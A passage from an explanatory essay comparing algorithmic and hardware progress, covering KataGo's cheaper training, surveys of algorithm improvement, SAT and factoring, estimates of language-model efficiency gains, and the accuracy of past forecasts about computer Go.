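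Experiments on a fixed program can help show how much of the 246 points that the line attributes to computing power is due to better algorithms. On the European scale, 246 points is about two and a half ranks. In the tests that Grace cites, a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 330 points on the usual Elo scale, or 1.4 KGS ranks. For AlphaGo beyond eight graphics processors, it adds about 0.8 ranks. So perhaps half of the gain that the line attributes to computing power came from the better programs that people ran on newer machines.

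Nor was all the growth in computing power hardware progress in the strict sense. Thompson and colleagues found two peaks in the cost of the machines. One came in 2008, when MoGo's developers used supercomputers, and the other in 2016 with AlphaGo. The rise in computing power since 1990, which they put at 390-million-fold, includes a growing willingness to pay. (They also give a figure of a hundred billion, but that does not fit a doubling every year.)

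### KataGo's cheaper training

After 2017, training was the largest use of computation, and the clearest evidence about it concerns software. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the original training run of KataGo, the program that Wang and colleagues later attacked. The run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, or 1.4 processor-years in total. Facebook's ELF OpenGo had used about 74 processor-years on the same model of chip. KataGo was slightly stronger, winning 239 of 400 games when both programs ran 1,600 simulations per move.

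Wu estimates that training KataGo took about 50 times less computation than training ELF OpenGo, and about 10 times less than training Leela Zero, a volunteer project that had run for years. He compared the number of network evaluations in self-play, weighted by the size of the network, so faster chips do not inflate the result. The estimate for Leela Zero is rougher, partly because some of its training data had gone offline.

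To find out where the saving came from, Wu removed one technique at a time in training runs of about two days:

| Technique removed | Extra training needed to reach the same strength |
|---|---|
| Mixing full searches with quick ones | 1.37 times |
| Forcing simulations of unlikely moves, then deleting the wasted ones from the training data | 1.25 times |
| Feeding the network summaries of the whole board | 1.60 times |
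| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |

The first technique resolves a conflict in AlphaZero's training. The network needs many finished games to learn who is winning, because each game gives only one result. But it learns good moves from long searches that improve on its first guess, and these leave less computation for playing games. KataGo ran a full search on a quarter of its turns and a quick search on the rest, and learned moves only from the full searches. This produced more games for the same computation without losing many good examples.

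Predicting who will own each point also helps the network learn from fewer games. When a player loses because one corner collapsed, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but a map of who owned each point at the end identifies the corner.

The six factors multiply to about 9.1, well short of the 50-fold saving. Wu thinks his short runs understate the techniques' benefits, since several techniques were still becoming more valuable when he stopped. He attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation, and he lacked the thousands of processors needed to repeat the earlier runs exactly. Work by Gundlach and colleagues on language models also gives reason to doubt that the factors can simply be multiplied. The evidence for the 50-fold saving is therefore stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it.

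About 2.6 of the 9.1 comes from the last two rows, which depend on the rules of Go, and even the more general techniques may help less outside Go. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) uses KataGo as its closest practical model but warns that the best way to divide computation depends on the game. Finishing more games is especially useful in Go because games are long, while a chess program may do better with more thoroughly searched positions.

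KataGo's developers continued training it, and according to Wang and colleagues, its networks had received the equivalent of more than 15,000 processor-days by 2022, about 30 times the original 513. Better algorithms had made it feasible for a small project to build a superhuman Go program, and the project then used much more computation to improve it further.

### Exchanging training for search

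Programmers can also choose how to divide computation between training a network and searching for moves during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can replace the other in the board game Hex. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, and saved 2,800 versions during training. An existing program plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, which gave him a fixed standard for comparison.

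Once a network had begun to improve, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. On the 9-by-9 board, it also let the program play equally well while searching about one-fifteenth as many positions per move, such as 10 instead of 150. More training can reduce the search in this way until the program searches only one position per move.

Jones was at first surprised that search could replace training so easily, since searching for one move takes so little computation. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise. Using ten times as much training compute adds nine times the original amount and cuts search compute to a fifteenth, so at this rate it reduces the total only if the original program would have spent more than about 9.6 times its training compute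 on playing.

A larger network might have made AlphaZero stronger at Go in the same training time. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found regular relations between strength, network size and training compute in two small games, Connect Four and Pentago. If the same relations hold in Go, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small for the computation used to train them. That is a long extrapolation from small games and a simpler type of network, and smaller networks also run faster, which helps when a player has a time limit. Even so, the strength a given amount of hardware produces also depends on software decisions such as network size.

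### When the method needs the hardware

When a method works only on powerful machines, progress can't be divided cleanly between hardware and software, because the shares depend on which improvement is counted first. AlphaGo without its neural networks was rated 1,457 on a machine with one graphics processor, which it could not use. Adding the networks raises the rating to 2,181, and then adding seven more graphics processors raises it to 2,890. In that order, software accounts for 724 of the 1,433 points gained, or 51%. If the graphics processors are added first, they add nothing, because the program can't use them without the networks, and software accounts for 100%. The 51% also depends on the starting machine, and rises to 89% if that machine has two graphics processors instead of one. These figures are approximate because the two sets of tests used different time limits.

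Jones's results in Hex show even more clearly that no single rate relates hardware to playing strength. Below a certain amount of training compute, his networks played no better than random, and tenfold more hardware added nothing at the bottom of that range. In the middle of the full range, the same increase added 500 points, and once play was perfect it again added nothing. With each step up in board size, the minimum compute needed to beat random play rose fourfold, and the compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold.

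It is more useful to ask whether the new method would have worked on old machines. In chess it often would have. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997. In Go, however, the same computer would have needed almost three minutes to run KataGo's largest original network once, at roughly 10⁸ FLOP per second.

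Training is a harder test for older hardware than play. Brundage thought that 10 or 20 years before AlphaGo, nobody could have built a superhuman program even with AlphaGo's algorithms. KataGo's more efficient methods make this less clear. Its original run recorded 241 million positions, one for each full search, and about one turn in four got a full search, which implies about 960 million turns. At an average of about 400 simulations per turn and up to 1.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per evaluation, the run used at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and perhaps half that, because KataGo used smaller networks in the first week. At the lower figure, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, which performed about 10¹² FLOP per second, would have needed about a century. The fastest of 2006, at about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, would have needed about four months at full speed, and probably several times longer in practice.

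If this is roughly right, no algorithm known today would have produced a superhuman Go program by self-play in the mid-1990s. By 2006, when Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, if anyone had known how, a government could have trained one on its largest machine.

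## How often do algorithms improve faster than hardware?

Go is a famous case because Go programs improved so dramatically, which makes it a poor guide to how often algorithms improve that much. Many general claims about algorithms also rely on unrepresentative examples. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, point out that the council's evidence was a single example, linear solvers, which are programs for one kind of optimisation problem. They collected a much wider sample to find out how typical such gains are.

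### Exact algorithms for 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers and sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves a single problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a network. They included only algorithms that find exact solutions. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grew more slowly with problem size. They did not count using less memory or spreading the same work over more processors.

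They calculated each gain at a stated problem size, n, and spread it over the t years in which the family could have improved:

yearly improvement = (operations_old(n) / operations_new(n))^(1/t) − 1.

One of their families is the maximum subarray problem. Given a list of positive and negative numbers, the task is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum. The brute-force method of 1977 adds up every possible run, which takes time proportional to n³. A method that Kadane found in 1982 goes through the list only once. It keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and remembers the highest total so far. This takes time proportional to n, so the gain is n³/n, or n². Spread over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, it looks like this:

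| Length of the list | Total gain | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 39% |
| 1 million | 10¹² | 93% |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 168% |

As with quicksort, the gain grows with problem size, because a list ten times longer requires 1,000 times as much work with the old method but only ten times as much with the new one.

Sherry and Thompson compared the yearly rates with the average growth in processor speed on a standard set of test programs from 1978 to 2017:

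| Problem size | Improvement of the median family | Families that beat hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% a year | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% a year | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% a year | 43% |

Hardware improved faster than most algorithm families at all three problem sizes. The median family improved faster than hardware only for problems with about a trillion items.

Few families are close to the median. Just under half improved little or not at all, even on large problems. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows like a fixed power of n, replaced an exponential-time one.

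A yearly rate also makes the progress look steadier than it was. Processors got faster fairly smoothly, but the average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm appeared. Progress on the maximum subarray problem stopped after five years, because any method must at least read the whole list. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites related work which found that about half of the problems in this collection already have an algorithm whose growth rate nobody can improve. That may partly explain why progress has slowed. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, and the share has been lower in later decades.

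The calculation ignores constant factors, so an algorithm that needs 4n operations counts the same as one that needs n. This would exaggerate progress if algorithms that scale better usually had large constant factors, as the theoretically fastest methods for multiplying matrices do. Sherry and Thompson worked out the constants for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and including these constants made almost no difference.

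### How many problems stopped being exponential?

The families most like Go are those that first looked intractable, the 31% whose first algorithm took exponential time or longer. At most 14% of all families could have moved from exponential to polynomial time, since any such move would show up as a gain of more than 1,000% a year. So fewer than half of the problems that started out exponential have become tractable for exact algorithms.

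Even that share is probably too optimistic for a problem already studied for years. The first algorithm in a family is often brute force, and sometimes nobody had yet tried hard to improve on it. One example is the optimal binary search tree, which arranges items so that a computer can find the most popular ones quickly. Checking every arrangement takes exponential time, but in 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to n³, and Hu and Tucker reduced it to n log n. Textbook writers may also prefer problems with satisfying solutions.

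Sherry and Thompson's method misses some useful progress on hard problems. They count replacing one exponential algorithm with a faster one as no improvement, because both would take impossibly long on a problem of size 1,000. Alpha-beta pruning therefore doesn't count as an improvement, although it helped researchers solve checkers.

### When a nearly best answer is enough

Go programs became superhuman without solving the game exactly, so they would not appear in a sample of exact algorithms. Li and colleagues searched for approximation algorithms for 118 problems, largely the same ones that Sherry and Thompson studied. An approximation algorithm comes with a proof of how far its answer can be from the best one.

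Their main example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour through a set of stops. Solving one instance with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time, even with analysis designed for that instance. An approximation algorithm always finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, in time proportional to the cube of the number of stops. Li and colleagues say it can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes. In the worst case, that many stops would take about 10¹⁵ steps, or over 11 days at a billion steps a second, so typical cases are presumably much easier. If the distances are straight lines on a flat map, other algorithms can get as close to the shortest tour as the user likes, in time that grows linearly with the number of stops, though with large constant factors.

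Approximation brought a significant improvement for only about a fifth of the 118 problems. Between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems have an approximation algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Approximation also raises the share of all problems that a computer can handle in linear time or better from 35% to 43%, which matters mainly for very large datasets.

Sixty of the problems have no approximation algorithm. Some are yes-or-no questions, which can't be answered approximately, and others have attracted too little interest. Where approximation does help, tolerating a larger error usually adds little further benefit. The one exception is the set cover problem, such as finding the fewest fire stations that would keep every district of a city within reach of one. A fast algorithm exists, but its guarantee weakens as the problem grows. For a million districts, it may use about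 14 times as many stations as necessary. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a much better result.

Li and colleagues think their results give reason to doubt neural networks. A network of a given size does a fixed number of calculations on each input, or a multiple of that number if it reasons in steps, so it can only approximate solutions to problems when the work they require keeps growing. If few textbook problems have approximations with a guarantee, many of the functions that networks learn probably have none either, and may be less robust than the algorithms they replace.

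Results in Go support this concern. Wang and colleagues showed that KataGo, which beats professionals, lost most of its games to an opponent trained to exploit it, and nobody has proved a limit on how badly it can play. But the concern is about the worst case, and a method with no guarantee can still do very well on the cases people care about. The one-fifth figure therefore probably understates how often people can get good enough answers to hard problems.

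### SAT, optimisation and the choice of examples

SAT programs are a good test of this because SAT has no known polynomial-time algorithm, yet people use these programs every day. Grace compared results from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 SAT competitions for formulas that appeared in two consecutive competitions. Across 189 such comparisons, the best solving time fell by an average of 19% a year. Doubling hardware speed every two years would cut solving time by 29% a year, so the algorithms improved more slowly than hardware traditionally did.

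As with the textbook algorithms, progress was faster on harder problems. Solving time fell by 24% a year for formulas that initially took more than 100 seconds, but by only 9% a year for those that took less than one second.

Records collected by the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva give a very different impression. One formula took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, about 180,000 times faster, though it is unclear what hardware he used. He chose his examples to show how quickly SAT programs were improving, yet they include a formula that no program solved within the time limit in any year.

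Grace warns that people tend to write about the algorithms that have improved most. She trusts competitions more than surveys written afterwards, and problems that someone singled out early more than problems that someone chose once there was progress to report. Most of her other results outside games have this weakness:

- **Physics simulations.** Software contributed about as much as hardware to progress in simulating fusion plasmas. For simulations of magnetic materials between 1970 and 1995, faster computers gave a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms a further factor of 10 million. Both examples come from a report that argued for more spending on simulation.
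- **Mixed integer programming.** This is the task of finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to buy. Some programs roughly doubled in speed every year. A test of one of them, CPLEX, covered versions from 1991 to 2007 and 1,852 practical problems, apparently all on the same hardware.
- **Linear programming.** Here the quantities can be fractions. Algorithms gave a speed-up of 3,300 up to 2004, compared with 1,600 from hardware, and then very little between 2004 and 2011.

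Grace estimates that algorithms contributed between half as much as hardware and just as much in all six areas she studied, including chess and Go. People often picked these areas because they were improving, so the figure for a typical problem is probably lower, which fits Sherry and Thompson's results.

### Factoring

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, and people have got better at it by switching from one algorithm to another. The simplest method, trial division, tries every possible divisor up to the square root. Faster methods look for two square numbers whose difference is a multiple of the target. For example, 91 is 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. Carl Pomerance's quadratic sieve, from 1981, finds such squares for a number N in roughly

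exp(√(ln N · ln ln N)) steps.

The number field sieve, which mathematicians developed around 1990, takes roughly

exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps.

These formulas leave out some terms, but they show how the methods compare:

| Digits in N | Trial division | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 200 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ |
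| 300 | 10¹⁵⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁵ |

The number field sieve is slower than the quadratic sieve on 100-digit numbers but about 30 times faster on 200-digit numbers, so testing it only on small numbers would have made it look worse.

Grace found that the largest number anyone had factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, gaining about 5.5 digits a year over the last two decades of her data. The computation used to set these records grew about 10,000-fold after 1990, and she could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware.

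At a growth rate of 5.5 digits a year, the record would have been about 112 digits around 1990. By the formulas, going from 112 digits to 222 with the quadratic sieve would take about 10⁸ times as much computation. People used only 10⁴ times as much, so better methods must have supplied the other factor of 10⁴. Two decades of Moore's law account for a factor of about 1,000 in the increase in computation, and using more machines for longer accounts for the rest. On this rough estimate, algorithms contributed more than hardware. But by the same formulas, switching to the number field sieve contributed a factor of only about 80. Either many smaller refinements supplied the remainder, or the terms missing from the formulas matter a lot.

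### Four estimates for language models

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers hold different variables fixed. These rates are much higher than those for most textbook algorithms.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, held fixed how well a model predicts text. They started from a formula for a model's prediction error, L:

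L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" models a network's error as depending on its number of weights and the amount of training text, with some error remaining however large both become. To represent better algorithms, it replaces these two quantities with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year, so a later model behaves as if it were larger and trained on more text than it really was. From data on hundreds of models between 2012 and 2023, the paper estimates that the computation needed for a given error halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. This covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

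Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, held fixed a general measure of capability. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k · log F + b.

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra computation, and b rises when algorithms or data improve. They estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among the best models, b was rising by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. One generation of Meta's models implies a factor of 4 and another implies a factor of 20.

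The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI. For a given score on an index of AI capability, the analysis finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them to estimate how quickly the compute needed falls. The median fall for 2023 to 2025 is 16-fold a year, and an average that weights the scores by the analyst's judgement is about 60-fold. Both figures include gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason step by step.

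Matching a model's capability is easier than reaching it first, because a later developer can train a small model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of an earlier model, BERT, with only 3% of the training compute. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out distilled models for a related reason. This exclusion may explain part of the gap between its estimate and MIRI's.

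A commenter on the full MIRI post thought the figure was too high because newer models are more likely to have been trained with the tests in mind, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which substitutes inference compute for training compute. The reply was that learning to reason is itself algorithmic progress. That is reasonable, but the estimate does not count the extra inference compute.

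In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running a model rather than training one. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Competition between sellers caused some of this fall. To reduce that effect, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, whose prices should be close to the cost of the hardware. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining improvement, about 3-fold a year, to algorithms.

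| Estimate | Held fixed | What falls | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Error in predicting text | Pre-training compute | 2.8 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Score on one test | Price of running the model, adjusted for hardware and competition | 3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined score on many tests | Training compute | 6 (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Score on a capability index | Least training compute anyone has needed | 16 to 60 |

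How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of achieving the highest scores on the science test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with similar halving times: 8 months from the 2024 estimate for pre-training, 6 months from a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and 7½ months from the threefold figure for running costs. The similarity is weaker support than it seems, because training a model with less computation is a different achievement from running one for less money.

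Epoch AI's post reviews the estimates for training, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year when their margins of error are included. Some share a weakness: they assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. The post's writer made that assumption in an earlier paper and concedes that without it the growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The writer's best guess for all training, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

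### Two changes that matter more at larger scale

A rate of tenfold a year would mean that training became a million times more efficient in the six years between the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe, since the designs of the two models don't look that different. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues offer the explanation that a few changes save more computation in larger training runs, so the measured gain from these changes kept rising as developers spent more.

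They tried to reconstruct the gains between 2012 and 2023 one change at a time. At the scale of typical notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, they could account for a total gain of 3,360:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between network size and training text | 3.7 |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6 |

The second row shows the gain from correcting a mistake. In 2020 researchers recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger network, but in 2022 others showed that the network and the amount of text should grow equally. The mistake had little effect on small training runs but a larger effect on large ones. On a logarithmic scale, where gains add instead of multiplying, the first two rows make up 88% of the total.

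A total gain of 3,360-fold is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. In small training runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same changes may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20 over the whole period. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, which would give a 32-fold improvement in a decade. So hardware may have improved faster than algorithms for someone training small models, while algorithms improved much faster than hardware for the largest developers.

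The measured rate also depends on which older method a researcher chooses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs of the same performance, but stays at about twofold when they are compared with ordinary transformers. The gain over LSTMs can keep rising without any new invention, as long as training runs keep getting larger.

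This reconstruction depends on a long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's post, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. A small error in the slope of either line becomes a large error in the gain at 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two scale-dependent changes still make up most of the gain if the difference in slopes is 25% larger or smaller, but they acknowledge that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

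They did not test better training data, which is probably the largest source of progress, according to Epoch AI's post. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text and with text that other models generated for training. The post also argues that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data could explain more easily than algorithms that need larger training runs. If so, estimates of "algorithmic progress" partly measure improvements in data.

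Moore's law is equivalent to a 1.4-fold improvement a year. Even if chips' performance per dollar had doubled every year, hardware would still have improved more slowly than all four central estimates in the table above. But the range in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes no algorithmic progress at its low end, so even this comparison is uncertain.

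## How good were the forecasts about Go?

The rates in the previous section were measured after the progress had happened. For Go, there are also forecasts made beforehand, because computers were famously bad at the game and journalists often asked when that would change. The table compares eight of these forecasts with the date AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, March 2016.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Basis | Forecast | Error |
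|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go player | 1997 | Weakness of existing programs | Perhaps 100 years, maybe longer | 81 years too late |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, co-designer of the chess machine Deep Blue | 2007 | Engineering plan | Within 10 years | None |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Trend in playing strength | 4 years | 1 year too early |
| Audience at a computing conference | 2012 | Show of hands | Nearly all: 10 years or more | At least 6 years too late, on one reading |
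| Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | 2014 | Judgement | Maybe 10 years | 8 years too late |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 2014 | Trend in playing strength | About a decade | 8 years too late |
| Michael Bowling, games researcher | 2015 | Judgement | 5 years at most | None |
| David Levy, chess master and games programmer | Before 2016 | Size of the game, and experts' inability to explain their moves | About 2035 | 19 years too late |

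These forecasts are a biased sample. People looked for old forecasts because AlphaGo had surprised them, and such a search tends to turn up the ones that were badly wrong. Still, all the large errors are in the same direction.

### Forecasts in print and forecasts from memory

Four of the eight forecasts appeared in print before the event. Hut's is in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), published a few weeks after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. He said a reasonably intelligent person could learn Go and beat every existing program within a few months. When the same reporter asked him about AlphaGo in 2016, Hut said he had been "way off, clearly" (Times article reprinted in the Deccan Herald, 2016). Hsu published his plan in a magazine, and Bostrom's forecast is in his book *Superintelligence*. Coulom told Wired in 2014 that a win without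 a handicap would take "maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions.

The other four forecasts are harder to check. Yamashita's and Bowling's come from Brundage, who was writing the day before the Lee match, when AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was already public. Brundage had asked Bowling at a conference the year before, so he was recalling a conversation after events had begun to support Bowling's forecast. Levy reported his own forecast in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* a month before the match, and said he had been telling it to anyone who would listen. He was admitting a mistake, so he had little reason to exaggerate it.

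The show of hands took place in June 2012 at a conference for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. The audience included many winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, took the question first and recalled that at a chess championship around 1980, everyone except him had been far too optimistic about when computers would beat the world champion. The moderator then asked for hands at 90 years and counted down in steps of ten. A fair number of people chose ten years, but only one man chose less than ten, and the others laughed.

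The vote is decent evidence that few people in the room expected a win within four years, but poor evidence for any particular date. Many people never raised a hand, and the answers weren't independent, because Thompson's story had just warned the room against optimism. "Ten years" could also mean either "about ten years" or "within ten years", and anyone who meant the second was right. The usual account, in which a room full of great computer scientists got Go wrong and one man got it right, is therefore too simple.

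People can also misremember a forecast within a few years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, recalled that "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee. Others looked up the figures and found about 65% on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus, two websites that collect forecasts from the public. He replied that he had meant only superforecasters.

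Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many older forecasts to their sources and found worse cases. In 1970 a Life magazine article quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up".

### Why the size of the game was a poor guide

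The most pessimistic forecasters compared Go with chess. The Times reporter calculated that looking 14 moves ahead in Go would mean examining about 10,000 trillion positions, even with good pruning. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, one move would take a year and a half.

Even if that sum is right, it doesn't support a forecast of a hundred years. Cutting a year and a half to three minutes requires a machine about 280,000 times faster, or about 18 doublings in speed. If speed doubles every two years, that takes 36 years, until about 2033. Levy's date of 2035 is close to this, though he gives no such calculation.

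The longer forecasts also depended on the assumption that a program must understand Go as a person does. The Times reporter noted that searching 14 moves ahead would give a computer no significant advantage, because it still could not tell who was winning. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs of the time, told him that a program had to "play smart like a person". On this view, a program could not become a Go champion until it had something close to human intelligence. The reporter wrote that a computer's victory would be a sign of such intelligence, a claim he withdrew in 2016.

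Levy made a more specific version of this argument. Strong players often say that one side has "better shape" but cannot explain or quantify what they mean. Levy reasoned that progress must be slow because programmers can't put knowledge into a program if they can't get it from experts. He was right that players often couldn't explain this knowledge, but AlphaGo's developers didn't need explanations because they could train a network on the players' moves.

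Programmers had disproved part of the assumption several years earlier. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) describes, with some disappointment, the strong play of Zen, a program built on Monte Carlo tree search. Its writer had thought that making a strong Go program might mean discovering how human thinking works, but people learned little about that from Zen.

A game's size is still some guide to how hard it is. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, listed nine games by number of positions, along with the strength of the best programs at each. Programs played perfectly in the three smallest games, which had up to 10²⁰ positions. They were superhuman at chess (10⁴⁵), equal to strong professionals at shogi (10⁷⁰), and equal to strong amateurs at Go (10¹⁷²). The order isn't perfect, since 9-by-9 Go has fewer positions than chess, yet programs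 only matched the best professionals at it. In 2014 someone could reasonably have used size to predict that programs would beat the best players at shogi before Go, but not when. Schaeffer and colleagues gave no date either, and wrote only that programs would "eventually" match the best Go players.

### What a stone a year would have predicted

Forecasting from measured strength takes three numbers: the strength of the best program, the strength of the best people, and the yearly rate of improvement. The rate was about one stone a year, as Grace found. The strengths have to be on one scale, and computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* gives a set of conversions. They count one amateur rank as one stone and one professional rank as a third of a stone, which puts a 9-dan professional at "9 dan" on the amateur scale. A handicap of n stones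 counts as n − ½. If a program wins with n stones against a player of strength h, its own strength is then roughly

s = h − (n − ½),

and the time until it reaches the top professionals, at r stones a year, is

(9 − s) / r.

In early 2012 Zen held a rank of 5 dan on the KGS server. The gap was therefore four stones, and closing it at one stone a year gives a forecast of 2016, which was correct.

The same calculation can be done for other years. In late 1997 the program Handtalk played three trainee professionals of about 6-dan amateur strength, received 11 handicap stones against each, and won two of the games. In 2008 MoGo, running on a supercomputer, received nine stones and beat an 8-dan professional. In March 2014 Crazy Stone received four stones and beat a 9-dan professional.

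| Year | Program | Strength | Stones to go | Forecast at one stone a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Handtalk | 5 to 6 kyu | 13.5 | 2011 |
| 2008 | MoGo | About 1 kyu | 9 | 2017 |
| 2012 | Zen | 5 dan | 4 | 2016 |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Between 5 and 6 dan | 3.5 | 2017 |

None of these is more than five years out, even the one from 1997, the year Hut suggested a century. But each depends on one to three games or on a single server's ratings, and the inputs are less certain than the table makes them look:

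- **Zen's strength in 2012.** Commenters on the 2012 blog post argued that 5 dan on KGS was only about 3 dan in European tournaments, and its writer came to agree that this was reasonable. That widens the gap to six stones and moves the forecast to 2018.
- **Zen's rate of improvement.** The post puts Zen at 1 dan in 2009, which is a gain of four ranks in three years and would bring the forecast forward to 2015. But computer-go.info has Zen at 3 dan in 2009, which halves the rate and gives 2018.
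- **The level in 1997.** The same site puts the best programs of 1997 at around 1 kyu, about five stones stronger than Handtalk's results imply. Starting from there, the forecast would have been 2006, ten years too early.

A sensible forecaster in 2012 would therefore have said something like "between 2015 and 2018, if the trend holds".

The trend did not hold. Zen beat one of the world's top professionals with a four-stone handicap in March 2012, and Crazy Stone needed the same handicap to beat professionals in 2013 and 2014. At a conference event in September 2015, Zen played three professionals, still with four stones, and an amateur with no handicap. It won only one of the four games, according to *Martin's Computer Go Adventures* (2015), Martin Müller's blog. The handicap had barely moved in about three and a half years, while the extrapolation required it to fall to almost nothing.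 Brundage also notes the slowdown in KGS ranks, and thinks Yamashita would probably have pushed back his predicted date if he had redone the calculation in 2015.

The 2012 extrapolation therefore succeeded partly by luck. Ordinary programs fell behind the trend, and AlphaGo then happened to make up the difference in one jump. It wasn't only luck, because the long-run rate of a stone a year already averaged over earlier stalls and jumps, such as the slow years before Monte Carlo tree search and the rapid gains after it. But the trend wasn't reliable to the nearest year.

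Bostrom used the same rate of improvement as Yamashita but still missed by eight years. He wrote that programs had been gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if this continued. At that rate, ten years implies a gap of ten stones, more than twice what the conversions above give. He may have counted each of the nine professional ranks as a full stone, when together they span less than three. His rate was accurate, but he overestimated the gap, which made his forecast too late.

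### Bets and polls on nearer targets

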